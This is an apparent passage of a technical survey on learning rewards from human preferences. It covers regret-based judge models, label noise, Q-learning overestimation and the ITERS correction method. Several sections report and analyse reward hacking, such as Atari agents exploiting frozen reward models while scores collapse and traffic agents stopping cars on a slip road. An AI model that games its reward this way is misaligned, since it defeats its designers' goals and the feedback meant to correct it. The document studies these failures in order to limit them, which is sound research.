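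The paper proposes that judges instead compare how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. It calls this shortfall the clip's regret:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the value of the best action in state $s$. An optimal action adds 0 to the regret and any other action adds a positive amount. The probability of each choice still follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with minus the regret in place of the reward sum. If every action has a certain outcome and there is no discounting, the values of the states in the middle of the clip cancel:

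$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(\text{start}) - \Bigl[\sum_t r_t + V^*(\text{end})\Bigr]$$

Suppose the warehouse cart is five steps from the loading bay and receives a reward of −1 per step until it arrives. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the bay and another shows it taking two steps away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the clip-sum model predicts that judges will split evenly. The first clip has a regret of $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$ and the second has a regret of $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$, so the regret model predicts that judges will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

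The paper proves that if judges follow the regret model and compare every pair of clips of some length infinitely often, any reward that fits their answers perfectly has the same optimal policies as the true reward. Only optimal clips have a regret of 0, so judges rank them above all others. A reward that reproduces the answers must rank the same clips highest, and those clips contain the best actions in every state. The result holds even if judges never err, the task can end at different times, or nobody knows the discount factor, all cases where summing rewards over clips may not determine the best policy.

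Suppose the judges make no errors, and the cart can leave either by a direct exit, which takes one step with a reward of −10, or by a longer route, which takes two steps with a reward of either −4 or −6 each. The longer route is better at −4 per step (−8 in total) and worse at −6 (−12 in total). Judges who compare single steps by their reward prefer a step of the longer route in both cases, because −4 and −6 are both higher than −10. Judges who follow the regret model prefer the first step of the longer route at −4 per step, where the direct exit has a regret of 2, and the direct exit at −6, where the first step of the longer route has a regret of 2.

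The regret model requires more of judges, who have to recognise good play. When outcomes are random, they must also judge the decision rather than its result. In the earlier gamble, where winning gave a reward of 11 and losing gave −10, such judges would rate losing above playing safe because gambling was the right choice, though many people surely would not. The paper suggests that people may be able to judge in either way, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

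### Testing both accounts on people

To compare the two models, the researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery task on a 10-by-10 grid. A van earned 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost 1 or 2 for each move, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The workers learned these rewards, expressed as dollar amounts, by playing, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

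The regret model predicted held-out answers better, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for clip sums and 0.69 for guessing. Neither model predicts people well, although some of the loss comes from ties, which each have a loss of at least 0.69 under any model. Among pairs with the same difference in clip sums, people still tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position more, which clip sums can't explain.

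The researchers also fitted a reward with each model and computed the best policy for that reward. With 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often. With 181 or more, both models always did, though the regret model's average return was nearly always a little higher. So in this task, using the wrong model mainly meant needing more answers. But the researchers had chosen some of the clip pairs to help the clip-sum model, and without those pairs that model did worse than random moves.

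Fitting the regret model is also harder because it requires the optimal values for a reward that is still being learned, and these change whenever the reward is adjusted. On the grid, the researchers approximated them with the successor features of a fixed set of policies. That is much less practical for an Atari game, where finding even one good policy takes millions of steps.

### Mistaking the advantage for a reward

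Most designers fit clip sums, whatever their judges are doing. Knox and colleagues worked out what the reward model learns if the judges in fact follow the regret model. The optimal advantage of an action is the negative of its regret:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

Both models of judgement sum a function over the steps of each clip and put the difference between the two sums into the Bradley-Terry formula. The function is the optimal advantage in the regret model and the reward in the other. The fitting procedure is the same for both, so if the judges follow the regret model, the network learns to approximate $A^*$, even though its designer calls the output a reward.

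Surprisingly, this mistake is harmless if the fit is exact. In every state, the best action has an advantage of 0 and all worse actions have negative ones. An agent that uses the advantage as its reward can therefore get a return of 0 from any state but never more. The best value in every state is 0, and the Bellman optimality equation becomes

$$Q(s,a) = A^*(s,a) + \gamma \times 0 = A^*(s,a)$$

Whatever the discount factor, the action with the highest Q-value is still the best one under the true reward, so the optimal policy is unchanged. The advantage is in effect the true reward after potential-based shaping with $V^*$, the ideal potential mentioned earlier. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may explain why fitting the clip-sum model works so well in practice even though the model describes people poorly.

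Q-learning is then unnecessary, because the agent could take the action with the highest advantage. The advantage also depends on the environment in which the judges made their comparisons. If someone blocks an aisle, the true reward still applies, but the old advantages may still direct the cart into it.

The argument also requires the best action to score exactly 0 in every state, which won't hold for a fitted network. For example, the earlier cart is one step from a goal worth 1, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Arriving now has an advantage of 0, and waiting a step has an advantage of −0.01. If the fit adds 0.015 to both, they become 0.015 and 0.005. The cart still goes to the goal if it takes the higher-scoring action, but if it treats the scores as rewards, it can wait forever and collect 0.005 per step, for a discounted total of 0.5, compared with only 0.015 for arriving.

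The remedy described earlier, continuing clips past the end of an episode with steps worth 0, brought the highest score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. Knox and colleagues also tried subtracting that highest score from every score in the state. In 90 small grid worlds, this removed every difference between agents that used the scores directly and agents that used them as rewards. Knox and colleagues advise against the subtraction in practice because it can change the best policy if the judges were in fact adding up rewards.

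### Changing the judges instead of the model

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tries to bring people's judgements closer to the assumed model instead of looking for a better model. In one experiment, people saw either the reward sum or the regret next to each clip of the delivery task. Their answers moved towards the displayed quantity, although nobody had told them to use it. A designer who could display these numbers would already know the true reward, so the experiment shows only that judges can be influenced.

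In a second experiment, people learned to calculate either regret or the sum of rewards before they judged the clips. Their answers again moved towards the model they had learned. Training people in regret also led to near-optimal policies more often than giving them no training. But training them in reward sums led to comparatively poor policies, so closer agreement with the assumed model did not guarantee a better reward.

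In the most realistic test, participants trained on the delivery task and then answered questions about a spaceship task with different rewards. Training in reward sums carried over to the new task, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the regret training tired people out, and those participants did report more difficulty concentrating. Regret is therefore harder to teach, even though it describes untrained people better. Changing only the wording of the question also helped sometimes, but the effect was significant only for particular models and settings.

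### Can a small error in the human model ruin the reward?

No model of people will be exact, so reward learning depends on whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward. Hong and colleagues studied this question for demonstrations instead of comparisons. Their learner uses a model of how likely a person with reward parameters $\theta$ is to take each action, and it picks the $\theta$ that makes the recorded actions most likely. The real person's probabilities differ slightly from the model's, and the researchers measured this difference by the KL divergence, which is 0 only when two distributions are the same.

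Their first theorem shows that for any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, there is a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The squared error in $\theta$ is more than half the largest squared distance between any two possible values of $\theta$. The recorded actions are the ones this demonstrator is most likely to take, so the error is not due to unlucky data.

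In one example, a learner infers a parameter $\theta$ from a single recorded action between 0 and 1. In the assumed model, people with $\theta$ near 0 tend to take low actions and people with $\theta$ near 1 tend to take high ones. The real demonstrator differs only when $\theta$ is below 0.001, in which case the probability density in a tiny window around the recorded action is a billion times higher. If the window is a trillionth wide, it still contains only about 0.1% of the demonstrator's actions, so the assumed model almost matches the real behaviour. But because the recorded action lies inside the window, a $\theta$ below 0.001 is by far the best explanation. A learner who uses the assumed model and sees an action of 0.9 will instead infer a $\theta$ near 1.

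Such a demonstrator is very contrived, because the deviations sit exactly on the recorded actions. The second theorem excludes such cases by requiring strong log-concavity. As a function of $\theta$, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $c$, so it can have only one peak. The expected squared error in the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ is then at most proportional to the error in the human model:

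$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\bigl[\text{KL divergence in state } s\bigr]$$

For example, with $c = 0.5$ and an average divergence of 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. Hong and colleagues explain the condition with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate should never make them switch to vanilla. They also found that this natural-sounding condition fails in a simple navigation task.

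The bound can be very loose when applied to a specific bias. Suppose a person discounts by 0.95 per step, the model assumes 0.99, there are four actions, and rewards are at most 1 in size. The formula for short-sightedness then only limits the divergence to 640, which is too high to be useful in practice. In experiments with grid worlds and a lunar-lander game, however, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the reward. The researchers also recorded ten people playing the lander game, who often misjudged gravity and crashed before reaching the landing pad. The error in the reward shrank as the assumed model came closer to a policy fitted to these people's play. Each of these rewards had only one unknown number, though, such as the position of the pad.

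A similar bound may hold for comparisons if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, because the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood is then concave in the weights. If the reward model is a neural network, the log-likelihood is generally not concave in the network's parameters, so the theorem gives little reassurance about the reward models used in deep Q-learning.

### Human judges in the Atari experiments

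In some of the Atari runs, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning labelled clips. Ibarz and colleagues told them to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, as the clip-sum model requires. Agents trained on human labels did about as well as those trained on scripted labels in most games, better in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

In Breakout and Pong, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball and get an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors penalised deaths, which do not affect the game's score, and the agent became passive. Contractors also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This was meant to encourage exploration, but it created what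 the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same useless behaviour.

Ibarz and colleagues describe these as attempts to shape the reward, or as cases where people wanted something other than a high score. The answers also look much like regret judgements. Hitting the ball in Pong earns nothing at that moment, but missing it loses the point. If the reward model had learned the exact advantage, these answers would have done no harm, because a good hit would score 0, like any other correct move, and a miss would score less. Instead, the learned reward evidently gave hits a bonus, which the agent could collect repeatedly.

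The contractors also made plain mistakes in 5% to 10% of their answers. To measure the effect, the researchers made the scripted judge give wrong answers at various rates. Rates of 5% to 10% made little difference in most games but seriously reduced performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes therefore explain part of the failure in that game, but not the strange behaviour in Pong and Breakout.

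### Label noise

Random mistakes shrink reward differences. If judges give the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the clips, a clip that they should prefer with probability $P$ wins with probability

$$P' = (1 - 2\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon$$

If each label is flipped with probability $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a true reward difference of 1 between two clips is estimated as 0.78, and a difference of 3 as 1.83. The clips are still ranked correctly, but large differences shrink proportionally more than small ones, which matters when the agent has to weigh a large reward against several small ones. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the labels contain no information, and above that the ranking reverses.

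A designer who knows $\varepsilon$ can include it in the fit and undo the shrinkage. Ibarz and colleagues did this by assuming that judges answer at random 10% of the time. Since a random answer is right half the time, this allowed for 5% wrong labels, the low end of the error rates they observed.

Estimates of real error rates vary widely. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) cites a realistic range of 5% to 38%, and a finding that human labellers disagree about 25% of the time. If two labellers make mistakes independently, that implies each is wrong about 15% of the time. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports noise rates of 4% in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, which are public datasets of human preferences about written responses.

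*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found even higher rates in two sets of human judgements about a simulated robot hand, where 60% and 55% of the labels contradicted the simulator's reward. The paper calls this noise, but people who answered at random would contradict the reward only half the time. Unless the excess is due to chance in a small sample, the judges were probably looking at something other than what the simulator rewards. Collecting more labels from the same people would reduce random noise but would not correct this mismatch.

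How much label noise hurts depends heavily on the task. Rajaram and colleagues flipped some of the labels in sets of 100 to 500 human comparisons, fitted a reward model, and trained agents offline with implicit Q-learning. For a simulated hopping robot, flipping 20% of the labels reduced the average score from 74 to 50. For a walking robot whose data included expert behaviour, the score stayed at 109, even though the correlation between the learned reward and the simulator's reward fell from 0.50 to 0.11. The score probably held up because implicit Q-learning stays close to the recorded actions, so a poor reward can do less harm when many of those actions are good. The largest drop they measured, 73%, was for a method that doesn't use a reward model.

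*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Im and Li (2025) that moderate noise need not prevent learning if the data are well structured. The structure of the noise also matters. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) compared uniform noise with mistakes that depend on the clips in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained simulated robots with RIME, a method that filters out or reverses labels that strongly contradict the current reward model. The table gives average returns over five runs when 30% of the labels were wrong.

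| Which labels are wrong | Walker | Half-cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Mostly pairs of similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs the reward model scores almost equally | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| A mixture of the two kinds above | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Mistakes that depended on the clips did more harm than random ones for the half-cheetah and the quadruped, but not for the walker. Results varied widely between runs, so the smaller differences may be chance. RIME has trouble with mistakes on close comparisons because those labels never strongly contradict the reward model. Its filter often brought no benefit. When compared with methods that do nothing about wrong labels, RIME was not the best in 94% of the half-cheetah settings.

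Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge makes more mistakes on close calls but is still right at least half the time. Li and colleagues flipped every label where the predicted difference was below a certain threshold, so the reward model learned to prefer the worse option in close comparisons.

Mistakes by real judges can do much less harm than random ones. In a pole-balancing task, a small vision-language model gave the wrong answer on 46% of pairs, but the agent trained on its labels still reached a return of −201, where 0 would be perfect. With the same share of random mistakes, the return was −2,237. Most of the vision-language model's errors were on pairs of nearly identical images, so the reward model could still learn that a tilted pole is worse than an upright one. A larger model was wrong on only 7% of pairs, but its labels led to a worse return than random mistakes did (−158 against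 −22, each from a single run). In a harder task, where a robot arm pushes a ball into a goal, the largest model was still wrong 30% of the time and none of the agents learned to score.

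## Why do Q-learning agents exploit errors in a learned reward?

A Q-learning agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, so it takes actions that the reward model overrates more often than ones it underrates. The reward errors on the actions it takes therefore don't average to zero, even if the errors over all actions do. Q-learning has a similar problem, called overestimation, with errors in its own Q-values. Double Q-learning reduces overestimation, but it doesn't help when the error is in the reward model.

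### The highest of several noisy estimates

Suppose all three turns at a junction have a true value of 5, and the warehouse cart estimates them at 6, 5 and 4. The estimates are right on average, but the Bellman target uses only the highest. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target for the turn that led to the junction is 0.9 too high. If that turn now has the highest estimate in its own state, part of the excess passes back another step.

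van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, build on a calculation that Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz published in 1993. If $m$ actions are equally good and their errors are independent and uniform between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, the highest estimate is too high by an average of

$$\epsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

This is half of $\epsilon$ for three actions and 0.89 of it for the 18 actions of the full Atari controller. Van Hasselt and colleagues also proved a lower bound that holds even when the errors are not independent or random. If the errors of $m$ equally good actions sum to zero and their mean square is $C$, the highest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. At the junction, the bound is 0.58 and the actual excess is 1.

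Overestimation can arise even without noise in the environment. In one demonstration, ten actions had identical true values in every state, and the researchers fitted a polynomial for each action to the exact values at a few sampled states. The highest of the ten curves lay above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial matched the values at the sampled states perfectly but overestimated more between them. This is a concern for deep Q-learning because neural networks are also flexible.

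In practice, overestimation varies between states and actions, so it can do harm that uniform overestimation would not. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared a deep Q-network's estimates with the discounted rewards its best policy actually collected, and found overestimation in all 49 Atari games they tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell when the estimates began to rise sharply. In Pong, the agent played optimally despite slight overestimation.

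### Double Q-learning

Van Hasselt proposed double Q-learning in 2010. The agent learns two Q-functions from different experience. To update $Q_1$, it uses $Q_1$ to pick the next action and $Q_2$ to evaluate that action:

$$y_1 = r + \gamma\, Q_2\bigl(s',\ \arg\max_{a'} Q_1(s',a')\bigr)$$

To update $Q_2$, it swaps their roles. At the junction, $Q_1$ picks the turn it values at 6. If the errors in $Q_2$ are independent of those in $Q_1$ and average zero, $Q_2$'s value for this turn averages 5, which is correct.

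The 2016 version, Double DQN, avoids training another network by having the current network pick the action and the target network, an older copy, evaluate it. This change raised the median score over 49 games from 93.5% to 114.7% of the human level. But the older copy shares many of the current network's errors. Right after each refresh of the copy, the two networks are identical, so the method briefly becomes ordinary Q-learning. Partly for this reason, the researchers refreshed the copy a third as often in a tuned version.

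In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) returned to the original idea and trained two Q-functions, each with its own loss and batches of experience. The Q-functions shared every network layer except the last. This agent overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of 57 Atari games and scored higher in 47.

The less the two Q-functions shared, the lower their estimates became. With entirely separate networks, the estimates were often too low, and separate replay buffers lowered them further. Scores did not improve as the estimates fell. Separate networks beat Double DQN by less than the shared design did, and also giving them separate buffers hurt performance substantially. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that a designer has to balance the benefit of independent errors against the effect on the rest of training.

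### Why positive errors last longer

With a correct reward, overestimation fades as the agent gathers experience, but slowly. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, analysed a small task in which the agent chooses a branch and then one of $k$ actions. All the actions on a branch have the same average reward, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. After the agent has tried each of them $N$ times, the Q-value for choosing the branch is too high by an average of at least

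$$\frac{\gamma\,\sigma\sqrt{\ln k}}{\sqrt{\pi \ln 2}\,\sqrt{N}}$$

For 18 actions, $\sigma = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 0.11 after 100 tries of each action and 0.011 after 10,000. Reducing the bound tenfold takes a hundred times as much experience. A branch with noisier rewards or more actions can therefore look better for a long time than one that is truly superior.

*Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) analyzes positive and negative errors separately. An overestimate for any action, however poor, can raise the maximum and enter the Bellman target. An underestimate has less influence, because the maximum can never fall below the estimate for the truly best action. The bound on negative errors therefore only has to follow an optimal policy, while the bound on positive errors has to cover every policy. As a result, the guaranteed rate at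 which positive errors shrink is never faster than the rate for negative errors, and it can be much slower.

In one of Lee's examples, a single state has two actions, A and B. Both give no reward and return to the same state, so both are worth 0. The discount factor is 0.9, the step size is 0.05, and A receives 90% of the updates. The estimates start at −20 for A and +1 for B. On the average path of the updates, A's error of −20 disappears after about 69 updates. By then, B's error has only shrunk from 1 to 0.97, and it takes nearly 1,400 updates to halve.

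B's error lasts because B has the highest estimate, so B's target is calculated from its own inflated value. The target is 0.9 times the current estimate, so each update corrects only a little of the error, and B is also rarely updated. A's target includes the same inflated value, so A's estimate rises above 0 and becomes an overestimate too. Lee cautions that the general theorem compares upper bounds, so positive errors may not outlast negative ones in every run.

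Chen and colleagues measure how much experience plain Q-learning needs to reach a given accuracy. This amount grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ when each state has at least two actions, but the exponent falls to 3 when there is only one action and therefore no maximum to take. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the difference is a factor of 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also show that the higher exponent is unavoidable for two common step-size rules.

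### When the error is in the reward model

All these results assume that the agent observes the correct reward, at least on average. The errors of a fixed reward model do not average out. In double Q-learning, the two targets become

$$y_1 = \hat r(s,a) + \gamma\, Q_2(s', a^*_1), \qquad y_2 = \hat r(s,a) + \gamma\, Q_1(s', a^*_2)$$

where $a^*_1$ and $a^*_2$ are the actions that $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ rank highest. Both targets contain the same learned reward. If the reward model overrates an action by 1, both Q-functions learn to value it 1 too highly. When one of them picks this action, the other confirms the choice.

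Suppose every state offers 18 equally good actions, and the choice of action does not affect the next state. The reward model's error for each action is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. An agent that acted at random would collect about as much learned reward as true reward. But the highest of 18 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.82, so the action that a Q-learning agent chooses looks about $1.82s$ better than it is. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this adds up to

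$$\frac{1.82\,s}{1-0.99} = 182\,s$$

The table shows how much better the chosen action looks, on average, than it really is. It compares a single choice in this example with ordinary noise, where each observed reward has a fresh error with the same standard deviation.

| Tries of each action | Fresh noise, one Q-function | Fresh noise, double Q-learning | Fixed reward-model error, either method |
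|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.82s$ | 0 | $1.82s$ |
| 100 | $0.18s$ | 0 | $1.82s$ |
| 10,000 | $0.018s$ | 0 | $1.82s$ |

The usual test for overestimation would miss the fixed error. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared Q-values with the rewards the agent later collected, but here the agent does collect the extra $182s$ of learned reward that the Q-values predict. The excess shows up only in a comparison with the true reward.

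Assuming independent errors is probably too pessimistic for a single decision. The reward model in the Atari study received only the last four frames, not the action, and the frames that follow different actions often look much alike. If every pair of the 18 errors had a correlation of 0.9, the excess per step would fall from $1.82s$ to $0.58s$. But in most tasks, unlike in this example, the agent can choose which states to visit, so it can seek out the states with the largest errors and stay there, as the cart did in the overrated loading bay.

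### When a wrong choice costs something

In the example, the excess of $182s$ does not reduce the true reward the agent earns, because all 18 actions are equally good. The errors can cause a policy loss only when the actions' true rewards differ. Suppose these true rewards also come from a normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independently of the errors. The best of the 18 actions then has a true reward of 1.82 on average. The agent takes the action with the highest sum of true reward and error.

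| Standard deviation of the errors | Learned reward of the chosen action | True reward of the chosen action | Loss per step | Total loss at $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82 | 1.82 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.03 | 1.63 | 0.19 | 19 |
| 1 | 2.57 | 1.29 | 0.53 | 53 |
| 2 | 4.07 | 0.81 | 1.01 | 101 |

Larger errors raise the chosen action's predicted reward but lower its average true reward. That average still stays above 0, which is what an agent would get by acting at random. Independent normal errors can therefore remove much of the benefit of using a reward model, but they cannot make optimisation worse than random choice. Optimisation does worse than random only if the reward model overrates bad behaviour by more than it overrates anything good, which can easily happen with behaviour that no judge has seen.

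### Training on a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues tested what happens when the judges stop correcting the reward model. For each of their nine Atari games, they took the reward model from the most successful run with all 6,800 labels, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps. A fully trained reward model should have made the task easier, since the new agent did not have to learn from a poor early model or a changing reward.

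The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than the agents trained alongside their reward models, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In the one run plotted for each of these three games, the predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed. The agents had found behaviour that earned a high predicted reward but a low game score.

The agents were very successful at collecting the learned reward, so a badly trained Q-network would not explain the collapse. They already used double Q-learning, with 18 actions and a discount factor of 0.99. Double Q-learning clearly did not prevent the collapse, but Ibarz and colleagues did not test agents without it, so it may have helped a little.

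One paper attributes the exploits partly to timing. The learned reward matched the game score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and an agent can exploit a reward that arrives slightly early or late. Suppose the true reward for picking up a parcel is 1, but the reward model gives 0.5 for moving up to the shelf and 0.5 for the pickup. If every clip that shows the approach also shows the pickup, both rewards add up to 1, and comparing clips can't distinguish them. A cart that repeatedly moves up to the shelf and backs away without picking up a parcel collects 0.5 on every other step, for a discounted return of about 25 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

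The three games in which the agents collapsed are also the three where rewards are hardest to find. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, many pairs of clips contained no reward. The judge marked these pairs as ties, so they provided little information about what earns points.

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. When the reward model kept learning, the game score sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels, but the score later recovered. Once an exploit became common in the agent's play, it also appeared in the clips, and the judge could mark those clips as worse. They compare this to adversarial training, in which a model learns from examples chosen to fool it.

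This kind of correction works best on behaviour that the reward model overrates, because the agent seeks out that behaviour and so produces clips that expose the error. The agent avoids behaviour that the model underrates, so a judge may never see clips of it. Demonstrations can supply some of the missing examples.

The frozen-model experiment cut off new labels and also trained a new agent from scratch, which may have taken a different path through the game from the agent whose play the judge labelled. The reward model may have been wrong about states that only the new agent reached, even if it was accurate for everything the original agent was doing by the end of its training. In the other six games, the labels already collected were apparently enough to prevent a similar collapse.

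### Nine misspecified rewards

Pan and colleagues studied whether more capable agents exploit a wrong reward more. They wrote the rewards by hand instead of learning them, so they knew exactly what was wrong with each. Their nine cases covered traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They sorted the errors into three kinds. A misweighted reward measures the right things but gives them the wrong weights. A reward with the wrong concept measures a substitute for the real goal, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A reward with the wrong scope measures only part of the area that matters, such as the speed of cars near a motorway junction.

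| Kind of error | Cases | Cases where the true reward fell | Cases where it fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong concept | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The researchers mainly varied the size of the agent's network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some environments they also varied training time, action precision or observation quality. More capable agents typically earned as much or more of the written reward, but in five of the nine cases they earned less of the true reward.

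The clearest sudden change came in a simulation of cars joining a motorway, where the true goal was a short average commute but the reward measured average speed. Agents with small networks merged their cars carefully and slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain network size, the agent stopped its cars on the slip road. The many cars already on the motorway no longer had to brake, so the average speed rose, but the average commute became much longer because the stopped cars never joined the motorway. This change was hard to predict from the results for smaller networks.

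In the pandemic simulation, the reward left out the political damage that restrictions can cause. Larger networks learned to impose restrictions before infections were visible. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but a real government might have struggled to justify acting so early. In the insulin task, the reward measured medical risk, while the true reward was the cost to a patient without much money. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used so much insulin that treatment became more expensive. Many people would see that as a good result, so whether the agent exploited an error depends heavily on which reward one accepts as the true one.

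Rewarding the wrong concept did not always do harm. In Riverraid, the researchers rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting and treated the game score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more points. However, a few agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

Pan and colleagues also found that agents can exploit a written reward even when it is correlated with the true one. The correlation was positive in most cases, including some where the true reward fell, but it was weaker for trained agents than for agents early in training. A correlation measured early in training can therefore be a misleading guide to how a trained agent will behave.

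### Is any of this special to Q-learning?

None of the agents in that study was a deep Q-network. Pan and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation, a policy-gradient method, for the traffic and pandemic tasks, where all four sudden drops occurred. They used soft actor-critic for insulin and IMPALA, which also trains a policy directly, for Riverraid. Agents trained without Q-learning have also exploited learned rewards. In a 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues, a policy-gradient agent playing Pong learned to hit the ball back and forth instead of trying to score.

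The maximum in the Bellman target makes Q-learning more sensitive to noise in its own estimates. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (Omura, Ota et al., 2025) compared two targets in a small task. One used the highest Q-value in the next state, as in Q-learning, and the other used the average Q-value over the current policy's actions, as in many actor-critic methods. Adding random noise to the Q-values before computing each target made the estimates based on the maximum settle above the correct values but hardly changed those based on the average. Without noise, the estimates based on the maximum reached the correct values sooner because they did not depend on the policy improving first.

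The noise in that experiment was new each time, so averaging removed it, but a fixed reward error would affect both methods. In the example with 18 equally good actions, an agent that averages over its current policy starts with almost no excess, because it acts nearly at random. As its policy shifts towards the actions with higher Q-values, it takes the overrated ones more often, and the excess rises towards the same $1.82s$ per step. Taking the maximum probably leads the agent to the exploit sooner, but any method that optimises the learned reward well enough will eventually reach it too.

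The replay buffer may speed this up, because a deep Q-network can train on the same overrated transition many times. Prioritised replay makes this repetition more likely, since a surprisingly high predicted reward produces a large error. Ibarz and colleagues ran the frozen-model experiment only with deep Q-learning, so it is unclear whether a policy-gradient agent would have taken longer to find the same exploits.

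## Which changes to training limit the damage?

In the Atari experiments, persistent exploits appeared only with frozen reward models, so the most direct remedy is to keep collecting judgements while the agent trains. This requires people's time throughout the run. Other remedies use existing judgements and lower the reward or the Q-values where the estimates look unreliable.

### Fresh feedback

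A judge can correct an exploit only after seeing it. Ibarz and colleagues drew clips at random from each round of play, so rarer exploits were less likely to reach a judge. If an exploit takes up 1% of the agent's play, the chance that a judge sees it is 63% in an early round, when 100 or so clips are labelled, but only 10% in a late round, when 10 are. Once the exploit takes up half of the agent's play, 10 clips will almost certainly include it. The agent may therefore lose true reward for a while before a judge sees the exploit, which fits the temporary drops in game score that Ibarz and colleagues saw.

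The judge must also be able to recognise the exploit. A 1.7-second clip can't show harm that builds up slowly, such as insulin doses that are each slightly too low. Longer clips would show more of it, but would add to the roughly nine hours of labelling that the full Atari schedule needed.

### Correcting a reward that someone wrote

Designers often start with a reward that is mostly right. Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, describe ITERS, a method that repairs such a reward while a deep Q-network trains on it. Each round has four steps:

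1. The agent trains for 10,000 or 20,000 steps on the current reward.
2. A user watches the 10 episodes that score highest under that reward, marks any bad stretch, and says what was wrong with it.
3. The algorithm makes 10,000 variants of each marked stretch. It keeps whatever the user named as the problem and randomises the rest.
4. A second network learns from these variants to predict how often the user has marked similar behaviour. In the next round, the algorithm subtracts $\lambda$ times this prediction from the reward.

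Because the user watches the highest-scoring episodes, they see overrated behaviour sooner than they would in random clips. They may never see behaviour that the reward underrates, and a mark can only lower a reward.

Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS on three tasks, each with a cost missing from the reward. A program stood in for the user.

| Task | Missing cost | What the program marked | Best $\lambda$ | Average number of marks |
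|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to a goal on a grid | Turning | Four turns in a row | 0.1 | 3 |
| Driving on a motorway | Changing lanes | More than two lane changes in five steps | 2 | 123 |
| Ordering stock | Deliveries | More than five orders in a week | 0.5 | 4.3 |

On the grid, the agent received −1 for each step forward, +1 for reaching the goal and 0 for turning, so the uncorrected agent turned on the spot and never moved forward. With the best $\lambda$, the corrected agents on the grid and in the stock task did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. For driving, Gajcin and colleagues compared only the number of lane changes, because the two rewards led to similar overall performance. That comparison shows that the marked behaviour became rarer, but gives little evidence about whether the driving improved.

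The method's performance depends heavily on $\lambda$. On the grid, values of 0.01 and 0.05 were too weak to fix the problem in 50 rounds, and 0.2 worked more slowly than 0.1, perhaps because the large penalty also discouraged good actions. The researchers found the best values by trial, using an agent trained on the true reward for comparison, which a designer who lacks the true reward can't do.

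The penalty also depends on the last five or seven steps, but the Q-network receives only the current state. The stock-ordering agent observes its current stock, which doesn't show whether its next order is the third of the week or the sixth. As with the cart that revisited aisles, the Q-network has to average over both cases.

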